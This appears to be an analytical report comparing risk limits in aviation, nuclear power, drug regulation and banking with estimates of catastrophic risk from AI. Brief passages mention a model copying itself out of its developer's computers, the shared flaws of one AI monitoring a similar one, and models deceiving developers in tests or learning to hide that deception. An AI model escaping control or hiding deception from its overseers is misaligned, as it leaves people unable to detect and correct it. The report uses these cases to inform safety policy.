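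The accident rate is a separate figure, which comes from counting actual accidents. Airlines worldwide now have about five fatal accidents per year in about 80 million flight hours, or one per 16 million hours. Even with accidents from every cause included, this rate is far lower than the one severe accident per million hours from which the British regulators started, but it is about 60 times higher than one per billion hours.

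A calculated probability is also not enough to get an aircraft approved. The FAA's rules do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer thinks it is, so a catastrophe normally requires at least two failures. A calculated probability of one in a billion does not satisfy the rules if experience shows that the failure can happen. However, the FAA may accept a result up to three times the limit as "on the order of" one in a billion. That number appears in non-binding guidance, while the regulation itself contains only the words "extremely improbable" and the rule about single failures.

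### The American nuclear safety goals

American law requires "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear power but does not define the term. Until the 1970s regulators relied on conservative engineering rules and did not calculate the risk that remained. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025 by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how that changed. In 1976 the advisory committee on reactor safety proposed that a serious accident, defined as one about as harmful as the crash of a mid-sized airliner, should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, two inquiries told the NRC to explain more clearly how safe it wanted reactors to be, and in 1986 it adopted two safety goals.

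The first goal is that a nuclear plant should not add significantly to the risks to people's life and health. The NRC uses two numerical objectives to judge whether this goal is met.

- For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people living within ten miles, the risk of dying of cancer because of the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying of cancer from all other causes.

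*Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) gives the usual conversions as 5 in 10 million per year for prompt death and 2 in a million per year for cancer. These imply that an American's background risk is 5 in 10,000 per year for fatal accidents and 2 in 1,000 per year for fatal cancer. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) points out that both background figures describe the United States in the 1980s and that nobody has updated them since.

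The NRC chose 0.1% because it thought people living near a plant would then have no special reason to worry. It added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant. The percentage is therefore a level the regulator is content with, like the lower boundary in the British scheme, not the point at which a risk becomes intolerable.

The second goal is that the risks of nuclear power to society as a whole should be comparable to or less than those of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks. Neither numerical objective measures this risk to society, because both are limits on individual risk. They also leave out contaminated land and abandoned towns. NRC staff reconsidered that omission several times, most recently after the Fukushima accident of 2011, when the commission decided only to improve its guidance on costs and benefits. Applying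 the 0.1% rule to AI would therefore limit each person's risk of death, but not how many people could die in a single event.

### From deaths to damaged cores

To estimate a neighbour's risk of death, engineers have to model the whole accident, including the wind, the evacuation and the effects of radiation on the body. It is easier to estimate how often accidents reach an earlier stage. The core damage frequency is the estimated yearly frequency of accidents that severely damage a reactor's fuel, and the NRC uses a working figure of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The large early release frequency covers the next stage, in which so much radioactive material escapes before nearby people can evacuate that some of them might die promptly. The working figure for this is 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, which NRC staff derived in 1997 by working backwards from the objective for prompt deaths.

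If core damage happens once in 10,000 reactor-years and one such accident in ten leads to a large early release, there is one such release per 100,000 reactor-years. The plant then meets the objective for prompt deaths only if a release has at most a 5% chance of killing the average person within a mile of the plant.

1/10,000 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 1 in 2 million per year

One in 2 million is the same as 5 in 10 million. White argues in *Risk Metrics* that the working figures are significantly conservative, so a plant that just meets them may be safer for its neighbours than this calculation suggests.

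Reading the core damage figure as a limit on deaths therefore makes the nuclear standard look about 200 times more lenient than the objective for prompt deaths. An AI developer could make this mistake to its own advantage by claiming that nuclear regulators accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster per year. The closest AI equivalent of core damage would be an intermediate failure, such as a model copying itself out of the developer's computers while other barriers still prevented serious harm. Extinction is a final outcome, so analysts should compare its estimated probability with the limits on deaths.

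### Goals and legal limits

The NRC has never made its safety goals or working figures conditions for a licence. In 1990 the commission decided that estimates of reactor risk were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. A plant does not break a rule by having a core damage frequency above 1 in 10,000, but if its operator asks for certain changes to the licence, the NRC expects them to reduce the risk or leave it unchanged. Legally, a plant provides adequate protection if it complies with the NRC's ordinary regulations, which mostly concern design and operation.

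*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, presents the figures as binding, stating that the NRC requires operators to demonstrate a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 and a large release frequency below 1 in a million. The large release figure is also out of date. The NRC proposed it in 1986 for further study, and its staff spent years trying to define a "large" release. In 1993 the staff concluded that the figure was several orders of magnitude stricter than the objectives for deaths, and the commission let them stop the work.

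The mistake is understandable, since other countries do have binding limits. Swiss law limits the core damage frequency of existing plants to 1 in 10,000 per year, according to Gordon and colleagues. Whether a figure is a goal or a law may not matter much when comparing risk levels, because either one shows what a regulator considers safe enough. But the American goals, unlike the Swiss law, don't support the argument that AI companies should face a legal limit because nuclear operators already do.

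### Targets for new reactors

Many countries expect new reactors to be safer than old ones. Gordon and colleagues surveyed the criteria of more than twenty organisations, and the table gives some of the results.

| Country | Core damage, per reactor-year | Large release, per reactor-year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 (early releases only) | Objective |
| Japan | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | Objective |
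| Canada, China, South Korea (new plants) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | Objective |
| Hungary (new plants) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | Limit |
| Finland (new plants) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | Limit |
| Netherlands (new plants) | 1 in a million | Practically eliminated | Limit |

INSAG, an international group of nuclear safety experts, also has targets of 1 in 100,000 for core damage and 1 in a million for a large release, according to Zamalloa-Chion. But the release figures are not strictly comparable, because Finland and Japan define a large release by the amount of radioactive caesium that escapes, while Hungary defines it in words. Regulators in Belgium, Germany and Spain set no numerical criteria.

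The American core damage figure is ten times more lenient than the usual target for a new reactor. American manufacturers had adopted 1 in 100,000 for new designs by 1990, and the NRC applauded them but declined to require it. An analyst who wants to know what society expects of a new technology has good reason to prefer the stricter figure, because the lenient one also has to be achievable for plants designed half a century ago.

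Britain and the Netherlands set criteria for accidents that kill many people. For an accident at a nuclear site that causes 100 deaths, the British regulator's upper figure is 1 in 100,000 per year, and it generally stops pressing for improvements once the risk is below 1 in 10 million. The Dutch limit depends on the number of deaths. For 100 deaths, it is 1 in 10 million per year. Because these criteria are expressed in deaths, they suit a comparison with AI better than any figure for core damage.

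### American changes in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a reform of the NRC, and the agency has since rewritten or proposed to rewrite many of its rules. The safety goals were still in their 1986 form when the NRC published its history that August. The first large change came on 25 March 2026, when the NRC announced new licensing rules called Part 53, as reported in Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*. Core damage is a poor measure for some advanced reactors, whose fuel may not form a conventional core. Under Part 53, applicants instead propose their own measures of overall risk and their own numerical objectives, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The NRC does not require a plant to meet those objectives at every moment.

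The final rule refers to the 1986 objectives for deaths but does not turn them into law. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticizes this, arguing that it leaves the rule without a single standard of "safe enough". In August the NRC published a draft guide on how applicants might choose their measures and objectives, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), and invited comments until 21 September.

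American nuclear plants have long had to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", which is similar to the British ALARP duty. A separate NRC proposal, published on 15 July 2026, would replace this duty with requirements to take specified precautions and stay within the dose limits, which would not change. The NRC argues that the duty can add cost and complexity without a measurable gain in safety. Holland & Knight (2026) describe the proposed revision of the radiation protection rules as potentially the most significant since 1991.

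Neither change makes the familiar numbers obsolete. But if the July proposal becomes final, American nuclear operators will no longer have to keep reducing radiation doses below the legal limit wherever they reasonably can. Britain would be a better example for campaigners who want AI companies to have that kind of duty.

### Both industries in the same units

Aviation figures are per flight hour and nuclear figures are per reactor-year, so they can mislead side by side. Zamalloa-Chion lists the exponents of many industries' risk limits, written as powers of ten, to argue that AI developers tolerate far too much risk. The exponent is −9 for a catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft and −4 for core damage in an American reactor. The units are labeled correctly, but a reader who overlooks them will conclude that aviation is 100,000 times stricter.

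Converting both to a year of operation gives a very different result. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours per year, with all 100 failure conditions at their limit, would have a catastrophic failure about once in 3,300 years. The American figure for core damage is once in 10,000 years. The aviation limit is therefore about three times as lenient per machine, although a reactor accident can do much more damage than a plane crash.

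The conversion to individual risk assumes that a passenger flies 50 hours per year and that everyone on board dies in each catastrophic failure or fatal accident. The passenger's yearly risk is therefore the hourly probability multiplied by 50. For nuclear power, the person at risk is assumed to live within a mile of one plant all year. The number of events per year worldwide is the hourly probability multiplied by 80 million flight hours for aviation, and the yearly frequency multiplied by 400 reactors for nuclear power. The flight hours and reactor count approximate the present size of the two industries, and the calculation applies the American figures to every country.

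| Figure | Risk of death for one person, per year | Events worldwide, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, one failure condition at its limit | 1 in 20 million | 0.08 (one in 12.5 years) |
| Aircraft, 100 failure conditions at their limits | 1 in 200,000 | 8 |
| Aircraft, recent fatal accidents from all causes | 1 in 320,000 | 5 |
| Reactor, core damage at 1 in 10,000 | Depends on what follows | 0.04 (one in 25 years) |
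| Reactor, large early release at 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million (prompt death) | 0.004 (one in 250 years) |
| AI, 10% risk of extinction in 10 years | 1 in 95 | 0.01 (one in 95 years) |
| AI, 0.4% risk of extinction by 2100 | 1 in 19,500 | 0.00005 (one in 19,500 years) |

On Hubinger's estimate, AI is the safest of the three by number of events but the most dangerous by each person's risk of dying. Event counts are a useful comparison only when the events are of similar size. The yearly probability of extinction is a quarter of the frequency of core damage that the American figure would allow worldwide, and hundreds of times lower than the yearly number of plane crashes that the aviation figure would allow. But each person's risk of dying in an extinction is about 2,100 times a passenger's risk from aircraft systems at their limit, and about 21,000 times the American objective for prompt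 death near a reactor.

A quicker calculation gives a similar answer for aviation, but only by coincidence. Hubinger's 10% is equivalent to about 1,200 in a billion per hour, so dividing by the limit of one in a billion suggests that AI is 1,200 times over the limit. This calculation contains two errors that nearly cancel. The limit covers only one of about 100 failure conditions, which makes AI look 100 times worse than it should. The calculation also leaves out exposure time. A passenger is in the air for 50 hours per year, while the AI risk is present for all 8,766, so this omission makes AI look 175 times better. For a pilot who flies 800 hours per year, the correct ratio would be about 130, and the quick answer would be nine times too high.

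At the low end of the estimates, whether the risk meets the standard depends on whether the standard is a ceiling or a goal. The superforecasters' estimate of 1 in 19,500 per year is within the British upper limit for members of the public but about 100 times the American objective for prompt death. The two countries disagree much less than this suggests, since the American objective of 1 in 2 million is close to the British lower boundary of 1 in a million. A risk of 1 in 19,500 is much too high to disregard by either country's figures.

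## Reading the accepted-risk figures of medicine and finance

Drug regulators judge each drug separately, weighing its benefits for a particular group of patients against the harm it may cause. They have no single limit like aviation's one in a billion, and the risk they accept can differ more than a hundredfold from one product to the next. Analysts who want a single number from medicine usually end up using a limit on cancer-causing impurities, which is an exception. Financial regulators do use fixed numbers, but these limit the probability that a bank or insurer runs out of money.

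### A vaccine withdrawn over a rare side effect

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In the late 1990s, it killed 20 to 40 children in the United States each year and put more than 50,000 in hospital, according to *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The first vaccine against it, RotaShield, reached the American market in August 1998. By the following July, the national system for reporting side effects had received 15 reports of intussusception, a blockage caused by the bowel folding in on itself, in vaccinated infants. The CDC recommended postponing further vaccinations while it investigated. In October 1999, its advisers withdrew their recommendation of the vaccine, and the manufacturer took it off the market.

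The investigations found one or two extra cases of intussusception per 10,000 vaccinated infants, according to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*. Even without the vaccine, between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 3,000 infants have the condition in their first year. Specialists at a later workshop agreed on about 1 extra case per 10,000, according to Peter and Myers (2002), *Intussusception, Rotavirus, and Oral Vaccines*.

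The decision was too complicated to show that American regulators will not accept a 1 in 10,000 risk from a vaccine. Vaccinating all of the roughly 4 million infants born each year would have caused about 400 extra cases. About 0.3% of cases in developed countries are fatal, so about one infant per year would have died. In trials the vaccine had prevented almost all hospital admissions for rotavirus. If it had worked as well in general use, it would have kept tens of thousands of children out of hospital each year and saved most of the 20 to 40 who died of the virus annually.

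On these figures, the vaccine would have done more good than harm. The advisers rejected it because intussusception is serious and because they thought oral rehydration (giving a sick child fluids by mouth) could prevent most of the severe complications of rotavirus. They were comparing the vaccine with the best alternative treatment rather than with no treatment. The vaccine also harmed healthy infants who would otherwise have been at low risk of a blocked bowel.

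The advisers added that their decision might not suit countries where rotavirus did more damage. Rotavirus was then killing about 452,000 people a year worldwide, or roughly 350 for every 100,000 births, and most of them were young children in poor countries. If the vaccine had prevented only half of these deaths, it would have saved about 175 lives per 100,000 infants. Ten of the 100,000 would have had intussusception because of the vaccine. Even at the highest fatality rate that Peter and Myers give for developing countries, 54%, about five of the ten would have died, so the vaccine would have saved more than thirty lives for each death it caused.

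At the workshop, David Salisbury of Britain's Department of Health asked what risk of intussusception the United States would have accepted to keep the vaccine. The participants agreed on the size of the risk but did not settle on an acceptable level.

### A riskier drug that came back

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, for multiple sclerosis in November 2004. The manufacturers withdrew it three months later because of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare and often fatal brain infection. Three patients developed PML and two died, according to California Healthline's *FDA Approves Restricted Return of Tysabri*. But studies had found the drug about twice as effective as existing treatments at preventing relapses.

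Researchers re-examined the patients from earlier trials and found no further cases of PML. The FDA then allowed a trial to resume in February 2006 and consulted its outside advisers in March, as FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab* recounts. The advisers voted unanimously to bring the drug back, and it returned that June on the condition that every patient register, acknowledge the risk of PML and attend regular check-ups. Katz, of the FDA's neurology division, also lists a prominent warning on the label and a recommendation to use the drug mainly for patients whom other treatments had failed or who could not tolerate them.

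The FDA did not know how large the risk was when it made this decision. MDedge reported at the time that the risk could not "be precisely estimated". According to FDA's *Natalizumab*, about 39,000 patients had received the drug by 2008, 12,000 of them for at least a year, and doctors had found two new cases of PML. By September 2013 there were 401 cases. Slides published by the National Academies give the risk for patients whose blood contained antibodies to the virus that causes PML.

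| Time on natalizumab | PML cases per 1,000, no earlier immune-suppressing drugs | PML cases per 1,000, earlier immune-suppressing drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 24 months | below 1 | 1 |
| 25 to 48 months | 3 | 13 |
| 49 to 72 months | 7 | 9 |

The highest figure, 13 in 1,000, is 130 times RotaShield's risk of intussusception, and PML is much more likely than intussusception to be fatal. Natalizumab still stayed on the market because its users already had a disabling disease, had few alternatives, and had agreed to take the risk. The slides suggest that fewer patients will need it now that other drugs are available, although some will not respond to those drugs. An accepted medical risk can therefore become unacceptable when a competitor produces a safer treatment.

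### The fixed limit for impurities

Manufacturing a drug leaves traces of other chemicals in it, some of which damage DNA and may cause cancer. The ICH, an international body that harmonises drug regulation, limits this risk. Its *Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2023) allows a marketed drug to add a theoretical 1 in 100,000 to a patient's lifetime risk of cancer. For an impurity that nobody has studied in detail, this corresponds to an intake of 1.5 micrograms per day. The permitted risk in early drug development is 1 in a million.

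Toxicologists derive such doses from animal experiments. They find the daily dose that gives half the animals tumours, using the most sensitive species and the most sensitive part of the body, and assume that risk falls in proportion to dose. If a dose equivalent to 75 milligrams per day in humans causes tumours in half the animals, then a dose 50,000 times smaller, 1.5 micrograms per day, should cause them in 1 in 100,000 people.

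A fixed limit is practical here because an impurity gives patients no benefit that regulators would have to weigh against its risk. Regulators relax the limit when the drug's benefit matters more. The guideline permits larger amounts in drugs for some serious or life-threatening conditions and does not apply to drugs for advanced cancer.

Zamalloa-Chion lists the limit as −5, the exponent for a lifetime risk of 1 in 100,000, but most other figures in the list are yearly or hourly. Spread over 70 years, the limit is about 1 in 7 million per year. Hubinger's 10% in ten years is 10,000 times the limit if the difference in periods is ignored, and about 74,000 times if both are converted to annual risks.

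The larger ratio is still an unreliable measure of how much stricter drug regulators are. The limit concerns cancer, which is not always fatal. The ICH also calls its risk figure "a highly hypothetical concept", because the true increase in cancer is probably much smaller than 1 in 100,000. Hubinger's estimate has no deliberate safety margin of this kind.

### Staged trials, consent and withdrawal

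Drug regulators can accept uncertain risks partly because they control how many people face them. Companies first test a drug on a few volunteers, then run larger trials if the results are good enough. After approval, doctors report side effects, and the regulator or manufacturer can withdraw the drug.

RotaShield passed through all these stages. About 7,000 infants received it before it was licensed, too few to expect even one extra case of intussusception at a rate of 1 in 10,000. In trials of several rotavirus vaccines, including RotaShield, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, compared with one of 4,633 who received a placebo. The difference was not statistically significant, but the manufacturer listed intussusception as a possible side effect and the CDC encouraged doctors to report problems. These reports revealed the risk after about a million doses, even though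 the reporting system picked up only about half of the cases. *CDC Reports on Postmarketing Safety of the Rotateq Vaccine* (Damlo, 2007) describes a trial of a successor, RotaTeq, that included 71,725 infants and found no significant increase in intussusception. Doctors in the United States have since given about 50 million doses, according to CHOP's *Intussusception and rotavirus vaccination*.

An AI developer can partly copy staged drug trials by releasing a model to a small group of users, watching for harm and then admitting more. That should work for harms such as fraud, which grow with the number of users and leave time to respond. It works less well for catastrophes. A drug's side effects do not spread between patients, so a small trial can harm only a few people. But a model that escaped its developer's control during testing, or helped one tester make a pathogen, could kill people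 outside the trial.

Withdrawal has similar limits. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies the way a manufacturer can recall a vaccine, and nobody would be left to withdraw a model after human extinction.

The comparison is also difficult because of consent. Natalizumab patients accept a risk to themselves in return for a benefit to themselves, and parents decide for their infants, but nobody has asked the world's population to accept the risk from AI. Comparing AI with risky surgery raises the same problem. The FDA restricts natalizumab to registered patients, who are the people who may get PML. A similar scheme for a powerful AI model would differ because its registered users may mostly endanger other people.

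### What 99.9% means for a bank

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its owners have at stake. It absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, so a bank with more capital can survive a worse year. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, lets some banks use their own estimates of borrowers' risk in its formula for required capital. The formula uses a confidence level of 99.9%. According to the Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), this means a bank should suffer losses greater than its capital only once in a thousand years, on average.

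For a one-year loan, the capital required, as a share of the loan, is

*K* = *LGD* × [N((G(*PD*) + √*R* × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − *R*)) − *PD*]

*PD* is the probability that the borrower defaults within a year, and *LGD* is the share of the loan that the bank then loses. *R* measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes depend on the state of the economy. N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. The whole N term gives the share of borrowers who default in a one-in-a-thousand bad year.

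Suppose a bank makes many one-year loans to large companies, each with a 1% chance of default, and loses 45% of any loan that defaults. It loses 0.45% of its lending in an average year and covers this from interest and provisions. The committee's formula gives an *R* of about 0.19 for such companies. In the once-in-a-thousand-years case, 14% of the borrowers default and the bank loses 6.3% of its lending. Its capital has to cover the loss above the average, about 5.9% of its lending.

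If the borrowers did not depend on the economy at all, *R* would be zero, almost exactly 1% would default every year, and the bank would need no capital under this formula. If the true *R* were twice what the committee assumed, the same capital would run out about once in 120 years instead of once in 1,000. The bank's safety therefore depends heavily on an estimate of how closely its borrowers are linked.

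The committee says it chose a confidence level that "might seem rather high" partly because such estimates could be wrong, and partly because some of what counted as capital absorbs losses less well than the rest. The 99.9% therefore includes an allowance for error, and the committee did not claim that banks would fail only once in a thousand years. The formulas have changed since 2005, but the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* still sets out capital requirements of this kind.

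The EU's rules for insurers, Solvency II, set the capital requirement at a 99.5% confidence level over one year. EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, which reproduces the law, says the requirement must cover all quantifiable risks, including those from insurance claims, markets and operations, but not damage to the insurer's reputation or the consequences of its strategic decisions. Skadden's *The Standard Formula* (2024) explains that the percentage means an insurer should be able to survive all losses except those that occur less than once in 200 years. Insurers also have a much lower minimum requirement, and regulators intervene in stages as an insurer's capital falls towards it.

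### One firm and 200 firms

A limit of once in a thousand years applies to a single firm, and a country may have hundreds of firms, so the expected frequency across the country is much higher. The table shows what the two limits imply if every firm's capital exactly meets the requirement and the models are right.

| | Basel, 0.1% per year | Solvency II, 0.5% per year |
|---|---|---|
| One firm fails within ten years | 1.0% | 4.9% |
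| Average failures per year among 200 firms | 0.2 | 1 |
| At least one of 200 independent firms fails in a given year | 18% | 63% |
| Ten or more of 200 fail in a given year, if independent | 1 in 53 trillion | 1 in 11 million |
| Ten or more of 200 fail in a given year, if all fail together | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |

The last two rows use the same risk for each firm and the same average number of failures. Linking the firms makes a mass failure of banks about 50 billion times more likely. Real firms are between these extremes. They suffer in the same recessions and lend to each other, and when one sells assets in a hurry, the price falls for all the other owners. The Basel formula allows for links among one bank's borrowers but applies to each bank separately, so it doesn't limit the probability that many banks fail in the same year.

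The probability of a banking crisis is what matters most to the public, and past crises give some idea of it. The Basel Committee's *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity* (2010) used two lists of banking crises in its member countries since 1985, one of 24 crises and the other of 34. Dividing by the number of countries and years gives between 3.6% and 5.2% per year, so a typical country has a crisis every 20 to 25 years. Most of these crises happened before banks adopted the 99.9% formula, so they do not prove it wrong, but they show that 0.1% per year would be a very poor guess at how often a country's banking system gets into serious trouble.

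### How much capital is worth holding

Regulators could reduce the probability of a crisis further by requiring more capital. The committee assumed that banks would recover the cost by charging more for loans, which would reduce investment and consumption. In the typical model it used, each percentage point increase in the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets lowered a country's output by 0.09% per year.

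The benefit depends on how much a crisis costs. The median estimate across comparable studies was 63% of one year's GDP, counting losses in later years. The median was 19% in studies that assumed the economy eventually recovers in full and 158% in studies that found permanent damage. If a crisis costs 63% of a year's GDP, cutting its yearly probability by one percentage point is worth 0.63% of GDP per year. The committee combined these costs with estimates of how capital affects the probability of a crisis.

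| Capital ratio | Probability of crisis per year | Yearly cost of extra capital, % of output | Net benefit if a crisis costs 63% of GDP | Net benefit if it costs 19% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (starting point) | 4.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8% | 3.0% | 0.09 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 1.4% | 0.27 | 1.71 | 0.33 |
| 13% | 0.5% | 0.54 | 1.96 | 0.21 |
| 15% | 0.3% | 0.72 | 1.92 | 0.08 |

Each extra percentage point of capital costs the same but prevents fewer crises than the one before. Net benefits therefore peak at a capital ratio of about 13% if a crisis costs 63% of GDP, and at about 10% if it costs 19%. If a crisis costs 158% of GDP, net benefits are still rising at 15%, the highest ratio in the analysis.

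This calculation produces a tolerated probability. Someone who accepts the 63% figure should stop adding capital when the chance of a crisis is about 0.5% per year, while someone who accepts the 19% figure should stop at 1.4%. The committee did not recommend a particular ratio, and it listed reasons why the benefits might be larger or smaller. For example, it left out the amount beyond the average loss that a cautious society would pay to avoid a disaster. To do the same calculation for AI, an analyst would need to know how much each precaution reduces the probability of catastrophe, and nobody has estimates comparable to the committee's.

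### Models fitted to calm years

In August 2007 the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs said the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If daily losses followed a normal distribution, even a loss of 7.26 standard deviations would happen only about once in the age of the universe. Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, concluded in *Why banks failed the stress test* (2009) that the model was wrong.

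Banks had fitted many of their models to data from 1998 to 2007, when the economy was unusually stable. Over the long run, Britain's economic growth had varied four times as much as it did in that decade, and inflation seven times as much. British regulators required banks to simulate a once-in-25-years downturn. The worst result in the 25 years before 2007 was a 1.4% fall in GDP, but over a much longer period such downturns averaged a fall of 3.8%.

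Assets that had moved independently in good years also fell together in the crisis, so a bank that had spread its money widely was less protected than its models implied. When Haldane added data from the crisis, a standard measure of British banks' potential losses rose by almost 60% on average. Assuming that other banks were in trouble at the same time raised the typical bank's figure by around 40%.

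Haldane also described a meeting before the crisis at which officials asked banks why they tested themselves against such mild scenarios. One banker replied that staff had no incentive to run severe tests, because in a shock that bad they would probably lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank anyway.

The official capital rules did no better. Tim Geithner, who headed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York during the crisis, said they "provided little warning of the approaching abyss" (quoted in Systemic Risk Centre, 2026). Regulators have since relied more on stress tests, in which they choose a severe scenario and check whether banks would survive it. Another article from the Systemic Risk Centre (2026) describes a 2021 Bank of England test in which world economic growth fell by about seven standard deviations.

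*What we can learn from stress testing for AI regulation* proposes that AI regulators learn from this method, noting that the tests introduced after 2008 revealed risks that banks' own models had missed. A stress test can be run without agreement on how likely the scenario is, which is useful because estimates for AI differ widely. For instance, a regulator could specify an attack on a developer's computers and check whether the safeguards hold. Because the test does not measure the probability of the attack, passing it would not show that the developer's risk was below any numerical limit.

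### Applying the financial figures to AI

The Basel figure of 1 in 1,000 per year limits the chance that one bank's losses exceed its capital, after which its depositors may lose nothing. An AI developer would seriously misread this figure if it claimed that a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of extinction from its models met the standard for banks. As a risk of death, 1 in 1,000 per year is ten times the British upper limit for members of the public.

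Finance is more useful for showing how correlation between failures changes the total risk. Robinson wants AI companies to have redundant safeguards. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 attacks and are independent, both fail once in 10,000. If the same flaw causes every failure, both fail once in 100, and the second safeguard adds no protection. A developer risks such shared flaws when it uses one AI model to monitor another trained in much the same way.

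Links between banks increase the danger of a crisis, because a country can usually cope with one failed bank but may struggle if many fail at once. Links between AI developers can instead reduce the risk. If one company's model were enough to cause extinction, 200 independent developers with an annual risk of 0.1% each would pose a combined risk of 18% per year, while 200 that could only fail together would pose a risk of 0.1%. An analyst therefore has to know whether a catastrophe requires one failure or several before judging whether links raise or lower the risk.

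Banking is a closer parallel to AI in the losses it can impose on outsiders. A bank's shareholders can lose only what they invested, while a crisis can cost the public more than half a year's GDP. Haldane later estimated the worldwide loss from the 2007–09 crisis at between 90% and 350% of a year's output, according to the Basel Committee. Because the owners bear so little of this loss, they have reason to hold less capital than the public would want. AI companies have a similar incentive, since a catastrophe could do far more damage than they could pay for. This is a reason for someone other than the company to decide how much risk is acceptable, although it doesn't establish what the limit should be. The parallel doesn't extend to recovery, because governments could lend to failing banks and economies could at least partly recover, but if an AI catastrophe killed everyone, no outside institution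 could step in and nothing could be recovered.

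## Choosing which industry to compare with

An analyst comparing AI with medicine could choose between accepted risks that differ by a factor of 1,300. The drug natalizumab stayed on sale although up to 13 in 1,000 of one group of patients developed a dangerous brain infection, while the limit on impurities in medicines allows a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100,000. Adding more industries widens the range, so the choice of industry may determine the result in advance.

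### The reference class problem

Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the reference class problem. Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that an event's probability can depend on how we classify it. For example, a 20-year-old driver in a quiet village is both a young driver and a village driver. If young drivers crash often and village drivers rarely do, an insurer has two accident rates to choose from, and neither is clearly right.

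AI belongs to many classes too. It is a kind of software, and most software has no risk limit. It can be a component of aircraft and medical devices, which have strict limits. It may also help people make weapons, and some of its developers think it could kill everyone.

The problem comes up twice in a comparison with accepted risk, first in estimating the probability of a catastrophe and again in choosing a standard to judge it against. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) got probabilities of extinction from AI by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the reference classes were interpreted and combined. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject such estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. People have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution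 and accidents that killed many people as reference classes, but in Narayanan and Kapoor's view, none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

That objection applies to the estimate but not to the standard. An analyst who holds AI to a nuclear limit only has to believe that the reasons for protecting a reactor's neighbours to a certain level are also reasons for giving people the same level of protection from AI. This doesn't require believing that AI fails as often as reactors do, or in similar ways.

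The choice of standard is still easy to bias. Behrens and Özcan compared AI with nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, and found that governments commonly define the acceptable level of risk in those industries, while AI companies mostly govern themselves. They wanted to learn from industries that have become very safe. That is a sensible way to find good practices but a poor way to find out how much risk society accepts, because it leaves out less safe industries that society tolerates. Social media may be one such industry. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that its harms are hard to trace to a particular product and that regulators have been slow to act.

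The age of an industry also matters. The same essay notes that in the early decades of the car, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility, and that transport has since had over a century to develop its standards. Holding AI to the aviation standards of the 2020s means comparing a young industry with an old one. A campaigner could answer that early aircraft mostly endangered the people who flew in them, so society could tolerate waiting for standards to improve.

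### Which features should match

Whether an industry's limit is a fair standard for AI depends on the reasons behind the limit. The size of the worst accident matters because regulators usually want larger disasters to be rarer. They can accept more risk when somebody can stop or repair the harm, or when people have chosen the risk for themselves. They also need to know whether the harm is accidental or intended, and how many uses the technology has, since engineers can analyse a single use far more thoroughly than an open-ended list of uses.

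Small failures can warn of large ones, but only if somebody notices them. A former ExxonMobil engineer distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns of extinction from AI. A driver notices a flat tyre at once but may not discover a flat spare until they need it. AI developers see an evident failure when a model deceives them in a test that tempts it to. If they then train the model to pass the test, they may instead teach it to deceive them without getting caught, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one. Aircraft investigators do not have this problem, because fixing the cause of one crash does not make the next crash harder to see.

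The table rates how closely each industry resembles AI on these features, taking extinction as the AI harm.

| Feature | AI | Aviation | Nuclear power | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Everyone dies | Weak: usually hundreds of deaths | Partial: many deaths, a region evacuated | Weak: harm to people who take the drug | Partial: worldwide, but mainly in money |
| Reversibility | None | Weak: airlines can ground a faulty type | Partial: land unusable for decades | Weak: regulators can withdraw the drug | Weak: economies at least partly recover |
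| Consent | Almost nobody has agreed | Weak: passengers choose to fly | Close: neighbours may have had no choice | Weak: patients agree to treatment | Close: the public pays for crises |
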